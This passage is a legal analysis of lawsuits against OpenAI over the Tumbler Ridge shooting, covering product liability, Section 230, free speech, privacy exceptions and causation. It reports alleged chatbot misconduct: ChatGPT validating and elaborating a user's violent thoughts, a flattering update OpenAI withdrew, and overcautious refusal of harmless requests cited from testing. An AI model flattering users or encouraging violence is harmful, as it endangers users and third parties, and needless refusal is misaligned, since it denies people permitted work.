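Judges had already faced the same question about social media. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes courts now having to apply terms from that litigation, such as "defect" and "design choices", to AI. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the same federal district as Corley, declined to decide whether social media platforms as a whole are products. She considered each feature separately and let some of the product claims proceed, including claims about parental controls and age checks. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending that reasoning to chatbots.

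A state judge in Los Angeles reached a different result in the case of K.G.M., a young woman who blamed social media for harming her as a child. The judge ruled that the platforms were not products, so the jury never considered the product liability claims, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. K.G.M. still won in March 2026, when the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Other California courts have ruled differently on whether platforms are products.

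The K.G.M. verdict should encourage the province because it means a plaintiff can lose the argument about whether something is a product and still persuade a jury that the company designed it carelessly. But K.G.M. sued over harm to herself as a user. The province would have to explain why OpenAI owed a duty to people who may never have used ChatGPT.

As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether ChatGPT is a product. One is most likely to come from the group of cases before a state judge in San Francisco. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs there allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to flatter and agree. The group's official name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, reflects the plaintiffs' claims and isn't a finding that ChatGPT is a product.

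### California's two tests for a defective design

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs have to show that it was defective. Showing that someone used it before committing a violent act isn't enough.

*Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) gives the California tests. A man was operating a loader on uneven ground at a building site when its load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a defective design in either of two ways:

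1. **Consumer expectations.** The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
2. **Risk against benefit.** The design caused the injury, and the manufacturer can't prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

Under the second test, the burden of proof shifts to OpenAI once the plaintiffs have shown that the design caused their injuries, and OpenAI would have to justify the design. The jury would consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the design was unreasonable, so it matters whether the province has pleaded strict liability or only negligence.

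Plaintiffs suing over chatbots like the first test because it sounds simple. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the case over Adam Raine's suicide, use it, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge families could argue that nobody expects a chatbot to encourage a distressed teenager's violent fantasies. The province's allegation that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe would support that argument, because a company's own statements influence what people expect.

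OpenAI would probably cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed her ankle injuries on how her car's wheel collapsed in a crash. The California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases jurors can judge from everyday experience, and required the second test for technical questions. People now have plenty of experience with chatbots, but few could say how safely one should respond after hundreds of hours with an unusual user. Corley might let a jury apply the first test to a shocking reply and require the second for everything else.

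### Safer designs and what they would cost

Under *Barker*, the plaintiffs don't have to propose a better design, but they will almost certainly do so because jurors will want to know what OpenAI should have done. The table gives a plausible alternative for each feature that plaintiffs have criticised.

| Alleged defect | Safer design a plaintiff could offer | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
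| ChatGPT engages with talk of violence | Stricter limits for a user who keeps returning to violent fantasies | Some novelists and historians would hit the limits |
| It validates users | Training that rewards agreement less | A colder chatbot, which some people would enjoy less |
| Banned users can easily return | Checks on phone numbers, devices and payment details | Less anonymity, and mistaken blocks on shared devices |
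| It lost its categorical refusals in May 2024 | Fixed refusals on listed subjects | Writers, researchers and people in distress get turned away |

#### Talk of violence

If ChatGPT refused to discuss violence at all, it would be useless for much ordinary work. Crime novelists write about murder, and historians of the Rwandan genocide have to describe mass killing. Filters also block harmless requests by mistake. When Paul Röttger and colleagues tested chatbots in 2023 with harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent outright.

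A better alternative would base limits on the pattern of use. It would tighten them for someone who spent weeks on massacre scenes, with images of self-harm in between, but not for a novelist who wrote one such scene. Some serious writers would still be restricted, though OpenAI could let them explain themselves to a person.

OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT already had limits, since it refused the shooter's requests 1,800 times. But few novelists are refused that often, so a system that looked for patterns could probably have distinguished her from them.

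OpenAI would struggle to argue that such a system is impossible, because it announced similar limits for users fixated on violence in October 2026. The plaintiffs couldn't use those later limits to prove a defect, but if OpenAI denied that the design was feasible, they could use them to show that it was.

#### Validation

The complaint that ChatGPT validates users is probably the plaintiffs' best design claim, because a safer design would take so little away from ordinary users. A novelist, for example, doesn't need ChatGPT to admire a villain's reasoning. Some people would miss the warmth, and a distressed user might stop talking to a chatbot that kept correcting them, but developers can make a chatbot kind without making it agree with users.

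OpenAI has also shown that it can change how agreeable ChatGPT is. In April 2025, less than two months before it banned the shooter, it released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The plaintiffs could propose a less agreeable version as the safer design and cite OpenAI's explanation as evidence of the danger.

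The withdrawal also helps OpenAI because it shows that the company noticed a problem and acted quickly. The plaintiffs would have to show that ChatGPT was still too agreeable afterwards, or that the shooter used the withdrawn version in the few days it was available. They would also have to address the roughly 500 times ChatGPT reportedly recommended professional help. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the April suits called ChatGPT defective partly because it did not direct the shooter to real-world help. If OpenAI's count is right, that allegation was wrong, and the families would do better to argue that other replies undermined that advice.

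#### Returning after a ban

The ease of opening a second account fits *Garcia* well, because the plaintiffs can object to it without criticising anything ChatGPT wrote. It is less clearly a product defect. Deciding who may hold an account is similar to a gym deciding who may be a member, so a judge might treat it as part of a service and leave it to the negligence claim.

Requiring every user to show identity documents would make it harder for banned users to return. It would also leave many of the billion other users worse off, including people who ask about abuse at home or an illness they have told nobody about. Checking devices and phone numbers would be less intrusive, but a determined person can get around those checks, and a family that shares a computer might lose access because of one member.

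A cheaper option would be software that flags users who mention an earlier ban, as the shooter reportedly did. Some of these users would be asking innocently about a friend's account, so a person would have to check. OpenAI can reply that it already had a system for finding banned users and that no such system catches everyone. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury would ask whether a better system was feasible at a reasonable cost.

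#### The change in May 2024

Edelson's firm detailed the allegation about May 2024 in *Raine*. It alleged that OpenAI had once instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing its GPT-4o model, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to keep talking and let users feel heard. Nothing in the coverage attributes this allegation to the province.

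The argument in *Raine* concerns a rule about suicide. The Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly talked about self-harm too, but the victims were other people. The plaintiffs would therefore have to show that OpenAI also removed a categorical refusal that covered her violent conversations, and that the old rule would have stopped the replies they blame.

They would also have to defend categorical refusals. OpenAI warned in guidelines published that May that a blanket refusal could seem uncaring to someone thinking about self-harm. That concern is sensible, since a person who gets only a stock sentence may close the window. But it is a much weaker reason for continuing a violent fantasy about other people. A jury could accept the May 2024 change for self-harm and still find that OpenAI went too far if it applied the same approach to violence.

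#### The autumn 2025 updates

In August 2025 OpenAI described how it was training its models to give "safe completions." It had previously trained them mainly to either answer a request or refuse it. Under the new method, a historian asking about a bombing might get the causes and consequences but no technical instructions.

Bot Mutiny relayed OpenAI's account that the shooter received these replies that autumn, disliked them and largely stopped using ChatGPT. If that's right, OpenAI has a good answer to any claim that ChatGPT needed categorical refusals to be safe, because a more flexible design apparently discouraged her from using it.

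The account also creates a problem for OpenAI. If the newer design was safer, the plaintiffs will ask why OpenAI didn't introduce it sooner. The rule against using later improvements as evidence won't exclude the change, because OpenAI made it before the attack. OpenAI can answer that it couldn't have used the method earlier because it had only just developed it. That would be a fair answer for safe completions, but not necessarily for simpler measures, such as making ChatGPT less agreeable.

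Because her use of ChatGPT had dropped, the plaintiffs would also have to connect the attack mainly to conversations from months before, unless the logs show that the newer version gave her violent material that the older one had refused to provide.

### Whether OpenAI should have warned users

A reasonably designed product can still be defective if its maker doesn't warn people about its dangers. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a California plaintiff has to show that the maker knew of the risk, or that the best scientific knowledge available at the time would have revealed it. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable company would have given a warning.

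OpenAI can hardly deny knowing that ChatGPT could be too agreeable, since it had withdrawn an update for that reason. It's much less clear what a warning would have achieved, because the shooter was reportedly looking for violent material and a notice that ChatGPT might validate her feelings probably wouldn't have deterred her.

A warning to parents makes more sense. If the shooter was 17 for part of the time, a parent who knew that long conversations with ChatGPT could make an angry teenager worse might have paid more attention. But the plaintiffs would have to prove that a parent would have seen the warning and acted on it. The obvious witness, the shooter's mother, was among those killed.

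The claim that OpenAI failed to warn users is separate from the one about the RCMP. Product warnings describe what a product may do to anyone, and they usually go to the people who use it. Even a perfect warning on every screen would have told nobody about this particular user. Failure to warn users is probably the weakest of the product claims over Tumbler Ridge, though it may work better for families like the Raines, who can say that a warning would have led them to supervise their son differently.

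### People who never used ChatGPT

Victims don't need to have bought or used a product to recover under California law. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), part of a car allegedly fell off while the owner was driving, and the car swerved into another. The California Supreme Court allowed strict liability claims by people in the other car. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because they have no chance to inspect a product or choose a safer one. That reasoning fits the students at Tumbler Ridge well, because they had no say in how the shooter used ChatGPT.

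The facts fit less well, because the car in *Elmore* hit people, whereas ChatGPT could only have contributed to the shooting by influencing or helping the shooter. OpenAI might also rely on *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which the court refused to make a manufacturer strictly liable for harm from another company's product. A manufacturer can still be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, and the plaintiffs will argue that ChatGPT did so through its replies to the shooter.

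A California appeals court rejected a similar claim in *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. The parents argued that the iPhone was defective because Apple had designed a way to lock such features while someone was driving but hadn't used it. Although the danger was foreseeable, the court held that Apple owed the family no duty and that the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote.

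*Modisette* is a serious obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, and perhaps a better precedent for OpenAI than any case about books. The plaintiffs' best answer is that FaceTime only distracted the driver and had nothing to do with why he was on the road, whereas ChatGPT allegedly helped the shooter develop the idea she carried out. If the logs contain only violent stories that she wrote and ChatGPT sometimes continued, that difference will look rather small.

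Strict liability may also fit the province's claim less well than the families' claims, because it compensates for physical injury to people and damage to property. The province mostly wants to recover public money it spent after other people were hurt.

### Product claims in Canada

If British Columbia's law applies, the plaintiffs lose most of the advantage of calling ChatGPT a product. Canada's common-law provinces (all but Quebec) generally require proof of negligence in a product claim. A buyer can sue without proving fault, under promises that sales law adds to the contract, but the people hurt in Tumbler Ridge bought nothing from OpenAI.

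Canadian judges ask many of the same questions about design. In *Rentway v. Laidlaw* (1989), a case about a truck's headlights, an Ontario judge weighed the design's risks against its usefulness, much as a California jury would under *Barker*. The main difference is the burden of proof. A Canadian plaintiff has to show that a safer design was available and that a reasonable manufacturer would have used it, while under *Barker* OpenAI would have to justify its design.

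A manufacturer in Canada must also warn consumers about dangers that it knows or ought to know about. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a British Columbia case about a ruptured breast implant, that this duty continues after the sale. A continuing duty clearly makes sense for ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps changing it. But the duty to warn would have the same problem as in California, because the shooter would have been the person reading the warning.

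The Gebalas' original Canadian lawsuit was subject to these rules, and its first claim, according to AI CERTs, was "product negligence". Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service would matter much less in such a case, since the plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness either way. They would avoid most of the argument about mushroom books but give up the chance to make OpenAI prove that its design was worth the risk.

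## Whether internet and free speech law protect OpenAI

Even if the plaintiffs establish a duty or a defect, OpenAI can argue that US law bars their claims. As far as news reports show, the only such defence it has raised is the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In its November motion, OpenAI argued that "conversations with AI chatbots" deserve the same protection as books and video games, McIntyre reported.

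The obvious alternative defense is Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of content that others supply. There are no reports of OpenAI raising it over Tumbler Ridge. Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case* reports that the company cited Section 230 in November 2025 in its response to the Raine family's suit over their son's suicide, but the article is an aggregator's summary and doesn't explain the argument. OpenAI could leave Section 230 out of a motion to dismiss and still raise it when it answers the complaints.

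Privacy law has come up only in OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs sealed. The company could also cite it as a reason for not calling the police, but no report shows that it has.

### What Section 230 covers

Congress passed the statute after a New York judge ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

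The federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Corley set out the usual test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Section 230 protects a defendant if all of these are true:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

ChatGPT is plainly an interactive computer service, so any dispute would be about publishing and about whose words the plaintiffs are suing over.

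### ChatGPT's replies

Section 230 probably doesn't cover what ChatGPT wrote, because OpenAI can't easily say that someone else provided it. Under the statute, anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" counts as its provider, and ChatGPT composed the sentences even though the shooter chose the subjects.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only recombines what users type and what other people wrote in its training data. That would work if, for example, the shooter had pasted in a violent story and asked ChatGPT to correct the spelling, because the story would still have been hers. The argument would be much weaker if ChatGPT had written the next scene. In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich treated Google's AI summaries of search results as Google's own content, according to the technology policy blog Techdirt. German law doesn't bind Corley, but she could easily apply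 the same reasoning to a chatbot.

OpenAI's best precedent is *Dyroff*, the case about the man who bought heroin from a dealer he met through a website. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected the site because its recommendations and notifications only helped pass on what users had written. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to replies that ChatGPT generated itself.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) helps the plaintiffs' design claims. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road after reaching more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat feature that displayed his speed, and their parents alleged that Snap knew users believed the app would reward them for going that fast. The appeals court held that Section 230 didn't apply, because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product and Snap had built the feature itself.

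Maya Gebala's complaint, as quoted by NPR, similarly alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was "built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Unlike the parents in *Lemmon*, Gebala has to rely on the content of messages. That shouldn't matter much under Section 230, since the messages she objects to are ChatGPT's own, but it matters a good deal more under the First Amendment.

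### The shooter's prompts

The shooter wrote the prompts, so someone other than OpenAI provided that information. It's harder to see how OpenAI published it, because her messages went to OpenAI and, as far as anyone has reported, nobody else saw them on ChatGPT.

Section 230 might still help OpenAI against the claim that it should have kept the shooter from returning to ChatGPT. In 2016 a federal judge in San Francisco held that suing Twitter for giving accounts to the Islamic State treated the company as a publisher, because deciding who may post is part of publishing. The appeals court upheld the result for a different reason. OpenAI could make the same argument about the shooter's second account. The plaintiffs would answer that Twitter's accounts let the group reach an audience, while the shooter's account gave her only ChatGPT's replies.

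A separate part of Section 230 protects companies that in good faith restrict access to material they consider "excessively violent". It could defeat any argument that OpenAI made things worse by banning the shooter, but it wouldn't protect the company from claims over what it failed to do after the ban.

### The failure to call the police

The closest precedent for the province's main claim is *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). Two men used a networking website for models to find women, lured them to fake auditions, and drugged and raped them. One victim alleged that the site's owner already knew about the men and hadn't warned its users. The appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar her claim, because the company could have warned people without removing or changing anything its users had posted.

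A call to the RCMP wouldn't have required OpenAI to change anything on ChatGPT either. But the appeals court mentioned that the owner of the modelling site had learned about the rapists from an outside source, whereas OpenAI learned about the shooter by monitoring what she typed. OpenAI can argue that making it liable for what its monitoring finds would punish monitoring, which is close to the problem Congress was trying to fix after the Prodigy ruling.

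That argument works better against a broad duty than a narrow one. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the same appeals court told judges to ask what the alleged duty would require a company to do, and to be wary if it would require monitoring other people's content. A duty to watch every conversation for danger might fail on that ground. The suit over the Florida State University shooting runs some risk of this because, according to PBS, it argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police may need to investigate. The province can argue that OpenAI had already done its monitoring in June 2025 and only had to contact police.

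The plaintiff in *Internet Brands* overcame the website's Section 230 defense but still lost. When her lawsuit went back to the trial judge, he dismissed it because the website had no special relationship with her and so no duty to warn her. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could easily lose for the same reason.

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. On 10 August 2026 the appeals court ruled that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Defendants with an immunity can usually appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss a case, but those with an ordinary defence usually have to wait until the case ends. Techdirt, which strongly supports Section 230, called the ruling "a huge deal" because it considers the quick dismissal of bad cases the statute's main benefit. If OpenAI raised Section 230 and lost, it would probably have to go through discovery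 before it could appeal.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The First Amendment restricts only the government, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the US Supreme Court has treated a court's award of damages as government action, even when the plaintiff is a private party. OpenAI can therefore raise a First Amendment defense against the families as well as the province.

Its comparison with video games refers to a strong line of cases. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors and refused to create a free speech exception for violent material aimed at children. California's courts have also protected broadcasters from negligence claims. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a girl sued NBC over a television film, alleging that her attackers had copied a scene from it. An appeals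 court rejected the claim because the film hadn't incited the attack. The court also worried that such lawsuits would make broadcasters censor themselves.

People chose what went into that film, but nobody at OpenAI chose the words ChatGPT sent the shooter. OpenAI can argue that its staff shaped those words by deciding how to train the model, much as an editor sets a magazine's style. But in a 2024 case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses its own views when it leaves judgments to an AI instead of its staff.

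OpenAI could also invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive information. In *Garcia*, the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, the judge let Character Technologies do this. It would be harder for OpenAI because the shooter was in Canada, and the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside the United States have no rights under the US Constitution. OpenAI would therefore have to rely mainly on its own right to speak.

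No appeals court is reported to have decided whether chatbot output is speech. The judge in *Garcia* left the question open, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was, according to FIRE, a free speech group. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the decision a "punt", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The settlement then ended the case. In the Florida State lawsuit, the victim's widow has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360 reported, but no ruling has followed.

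FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for *Garcia*, warned of "devastating consequences" for free speech if courts decide that chatbot output isn't speech. The warning has some merit, because a state could order chatbots not to criticise its governor if their output had no protection at all. Corley would have good reason to avoid such a ruling, but she could accept that ChatGPT's replies are speech and still let some of the claims proceed.

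### Incitement and helping with a crime

The exception for incitement is very narrow. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech loses protection if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Under that test, a reply from the summer of 2025 can't have incited an attack the following February. The shooter's exchanges on the day of the attack are close enough in time, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that someone meant them to cause violence. The law has no established way to prove a language model's intentions.

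The exception for aiding a crime doesn't require the crime to be imminent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a man followed its instructions to murder three people. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI would not make a similar concession, since its rules forbid using ChatGPT for violence and it says the model refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times.

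The families' aiding-and-abetting claim is therefore much more likely to fail for lack of proof than because of the First Amendment. If they could prove that OpenAI knowingly helped with the attack, the Constitution probably wouldn't protect the company.

The harder cases are the negligence and product claims, which don't require knowledge or intent. *Weirum*, the case about the radio station's contest, helps the plaintiffs because the California Supreme Court rejected the station's free speech defence, writing that the First Amendment doesn't excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". In later decisions, including *Olivia N.*, California courts have read *Weirum* narrowly, as a case about a broadcaster that urged its listeners to do something dangerous.

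ChatGPT's reported replies differ a lot in how well the First Amendment would protect them. Violent fiction has the strongest claim to protection, even when it's revolting. Practical advice about the gun-related object has the weakest, because it is closer to the manual in *Rice* than to a novel. Praise and validation are somewhere in between. Private encouragement can lose protection. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, but she knew what he was about to do.

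Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara, thinks free speech is the main issue in these lawsuits. He asked NPR whether they are "the right way to regulate speech", even if speech sometimes contributes to bad choices. His concern is fair when applied to ChatGPT's stories but less persuasive when applied to how OpenAI checks for banned users, because a court could examine those checks without judging ChatGPT's replies.

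### Why silence is different

The province's main claim is that OpenAI should have called the RCMP. This claim doesn't depend on what ChatGPT wrote, because a jury could accept it even if every reply had been a polite refusal. The shooter's messages would be evidence of what she might do, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment allows courts to use a person's words as evidence of motive or intent.

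The comparison with books and video games therefore does little to help OpenAI on this claim, because a book publisher doesn't read its customers' private thoughts and employ people to decide which customers are dangerous.

OpenAI would need to argue instead that liability for silence forces it to speak. The First Amendment limits when the government can compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they define terms like hate speech and extremism. But that law required companies to give opinions on controversial subjects, while telling the police what a user wrote is reporting facts. Other laws already require such reports from therapists, teachers and online services that find images of child abuse.

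The possibility that users would censor themselves is a more serious free speech concern, but it applies much less to the narrow duty the province needs to establish. So OpenAI could win its First Amendment argument about ChatGPT's replies and still have to defend its decision not to call the police.

OpenAI would also lose most of this protection if the cases were moved to Canada, as it has asked. Section 230 isn't part of Canadian law, and Canada's constitutional guarantee of free expression doesn't apply directly to lawsuits between private parties. If Corley kept the cases but applied British Columbia's law, OpenAI could probably still use both American defences, because they limit what a US court can do.

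### Whether privacy law allowed a call

Privacy laws in both countries restrict when a company can share the private messages it holds, but they make exceptions for danger. The table lists the most relevant exceptions.

| Law | Who may receive the information | What the company must believe | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, emergencies | A US public authority | In good faith, that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Not required |
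| Canada's federal privacy act, emergencies | Anyone who needs it because of the emergency | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | In writing, without delay |
| Canada's federal privacy act, offences | A government institution | On reasonable grounds, that the information relates to an offence, including one about to happen | Not required |
| British Columbia's privacy act | Not limited to the police | On reasonable grounds, that compelling circumstances affect someone's health or safety | By mail |

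These exceptions permit companies to disclose information but don't require it. The plaintiffs therefore can't use them to establish a duty to disclose, but could cite them if OpenAI argued that the law prohibited disclosure.

If the plaintiffs are right that reviewers saw a credible threat to real people, Canadian law almost certainly allowed OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. British Columbia's exception fits best because it doesn't require an attack to be imminent. However, it requires notifying the user, and few people would want to tell a potentially violent user that the police know about her. OpenAI could have avoided giving notice by relying on the federal exception for offences, if it had reasonable grounds to think she was about to commit one.

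The US exception is narrower. The Act defines a public authority as an American one, so it doesn't clearly let a company send message contents directly to the RCMP. OpenAI could have gone through the FBI, as it later did with the Brazilian farmer. It could also have given the RCMP her name and account details without the conversations, because the Act doesn't stop companies from giving such records to foreign police. That tip would have contained little information, but the RCMP could have asked for more.

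The US emergency exception requires a company to believe there is an emergency, so it probably didn't apply if OpenAI is right that its staff found no credible and imminent planning. This would be OpenAI's best privacy argument, but it only works if the Act covers ChatGPT, which Corley has said OpenAI didn't show. A California appeals court held in 2024 that the Act doesn't protect messages that a company can access for its own business purposes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the state's Supreme Court to reject that reading, according to its *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), which lists the case as pending. OpenAI has staff read some conversations, so it would have trouble claiming the Act's protection under the appeals court's reading.

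OpenAI's argument in another lawsuit would make it even harder to use privacy as an excuse. In August 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because users agree to terms that say their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure with a user's consent, which the shooter presumably gave if accepting those terms counts as consent.

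OpenAI also lost a privacy argument in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein ordered it to give copyright plaintiffs 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Edelson PC (2026). He reasoned that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company (National Law Review). That ruling is less useful to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because handing over anonymous records under a court order is much less intrusive than giving the police someone's name.

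Comparing ChatGPT to a therapist wouldn't make the excuse valid. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for the shooter, McIntyre reported. Therapists have much stricter duties of confidentiality than software companies, yet the court in *Tarasoff* wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

OpenAI's explanation doesn't rely on privacy law either. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company didn't make a referral because of its own threshold, which it has since loosened.

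## Whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, and who else may be at fault

Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the RCMP in June 2025 and was careless not to, it owes nothing for that failure if the shooter would have attacked anyway. At trial the province has to prove that a call would probably have stopped her, a higher standard than the "could have" in the complaint Weichel quoted.

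### The standard of proof

A California jury decides whether the defendant's failure was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A failure doesn't count as one if the same harm would have happened without it. Courts in British Columbia apply much the same test. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), an appeal from the province about a motorcycle crash, the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that plaintiffs must normally show they would not have been hurt but for the defendant's negligence.

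In both places, causation is all or nothing. If a jury thinks a call had a 40 percent chance of stopping the attack, the plaintiffs lose this claim entirely rather than recovering 40 percent of their losses.

This rule can be harsh on victims of crime. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), several men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex whose owners knew it was dangerous. She argued that guards and working gates would have protected her. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim before trial because nobody knew who the men were or how they got in, so she couldn't show that better security would probably have stopped them.

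The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are better placed, since a call would have been about the person who later carried out the attack. *Landeros v. Flood* (1976) is closer to their case. A doctor allegedly failed to recognise and report that someone was beating a small girl, and she went home and was injured again. The California Supreme Court let her sue the doctor. But another hospital reported the later injuries, and the authorities took the girl into protective custody, so it was fairly easy to see what an earlier report would have achieved. Nobody sent the RCMP a report about the shooter's chats before the attack, so the plaintiffs have no such comparison.

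### What the RCMP already knew

Dwayne McDonald, who led the RCMP in British Columbia at the time of the attack, said officers had been to the shooter's home several times over the previous few years and had apprehended her under the province's Mental Health Act, according to CTV News. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes search-warrant documents in which police wrote that she had mental health problems and was fascinated by firearms. Police wrote this after the shooting, so it doesn't show what they thought of her in June 2025.

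Global News (2026) reported that officers had also seized guns from the home about two years before the attack, and that the owner later got them back through a court petition. Police laid no charges. The shooter's firearms licence expired in 2024, according to Unpublished.ca (2026), a site that reposts other outlets' news. If that's right, she probably couldn't legally keep a gun of her own when OpenAI reviewed her account.

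The reasons for returning the guns aren't public. Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, told CJDC-TV that owners have a "legal right" to apply to get their guns back. A court's approval of such an application doesn't by itself suggest that anyone was careless.

McDonald didn't give the date of the return, which could matter a great deal. According to a complaint that the FBI filed in October 2026, the shooter was already writing about a returned gun in December 2025, so the return could have happened before or after OpenAI's review. If the police still had the guns in June, police or prosecutors could have shown the judge a report from OpenAI.

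It is less clear that she used those guns. Three days after the attack, McDonald said police had never seized the two firearms they believed she had used, one at home and one at the school. But the shooter allegedly told an online contact that she planned to use a gun the RCMP had taken and returned, according to La Presse Canadienne's *L'enquête du FBI dévoile des détails sur les armes de la tireuse* (2026). Both could be true if she changed her mind. The RCMP had still not publicly identified the guns in October, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). If McDonald was right, keeping the returned guns away from her would not have disarmed her.

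### What police and courts could have done in June 2025

If OpenAI had called the police, officers would probably have talked to the shooter and her family first. The police and the courts also had several stronger powers.

| Power | What it required | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Apprehension under the Mental Health Act | An apparent mental disorder, and behaviour likely to endanger her or others | Until a doctor examined her; then 48 hours with one medical certificate, or a month with two, renewable |
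| Emergency weapons ban (Canada's "red flag" law) | A judge persuaded that, for safety, she shouldn't have weapons | Up to 30 days |
| Search for and seizure of weapons | Reasonable grounds to think it unsafe for her to have them, and usually a warrant | Up to five years, if a judge then banned her from having weapons |
| Peace bond, a court order to keep the peace | Reasonable fear of a serious violent offence, and the attorney general's consent | Usually up to 12 months |

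(CTV News gave 72 hours as the point at which a hospital can release someone. That is Ontario's limit for a first assessment.)

Some of these procedures work differently for minors, and the shooter may still have been one. The family's guns further complicated matters because they lawfully belonged to someone else. But if a judge had banned her from having weapons, police could have asked for an order limiting how anyone living with her kept theirs.

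A criminal charge looks less likely. Threatening to kill someone is an offence in Canada, but prosecutors must prove the person meant the words to intimidate or to be taken seriously. That would be hard to prove for messages typed privately to a chatbot.

The province can argue that a call from OpenAI would have prevented the attack because RCMP officers would have recognised the name and address, and had already used two of the powers in the table at that home. OpenAI can argue from the same history that a call would not have prevented it. The police had known about her mental health for years and had once removed the guns from her home, but she was still able to arm herself.

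The province has the better argument about whether the RCMP would have responded at all. Whether the response would have lasted is much harder.

### From June to February

A 48-hour hospital stay or a 30-day ban in June would have ended long before February. A call to the police would have stopped the attack directly only if it had led to a longer order or to treatment that worked. Otherwise the province has to rely on a less direct effect, for example that a visit from officers would have led the shooter's mother to move the guns to a relative's house. The mother cannot testify about what she would have done, because the shooter killed her.

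The best public evidence about those eight months is the FBI's complaint against James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state who goes by Melody. US authorities allege that Bryant was in contact with the shooter for six months before the attack, gave the shooter advice and money, and explained how to keep the plan secret (ABC News, *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say*, 2026). Bryant has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country (Owen, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*, 2026). On 7 December a judge kept her in custody before trial (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders alleged Tumbler Ridge shooting co-conspirator to remain in custody*, 2026).

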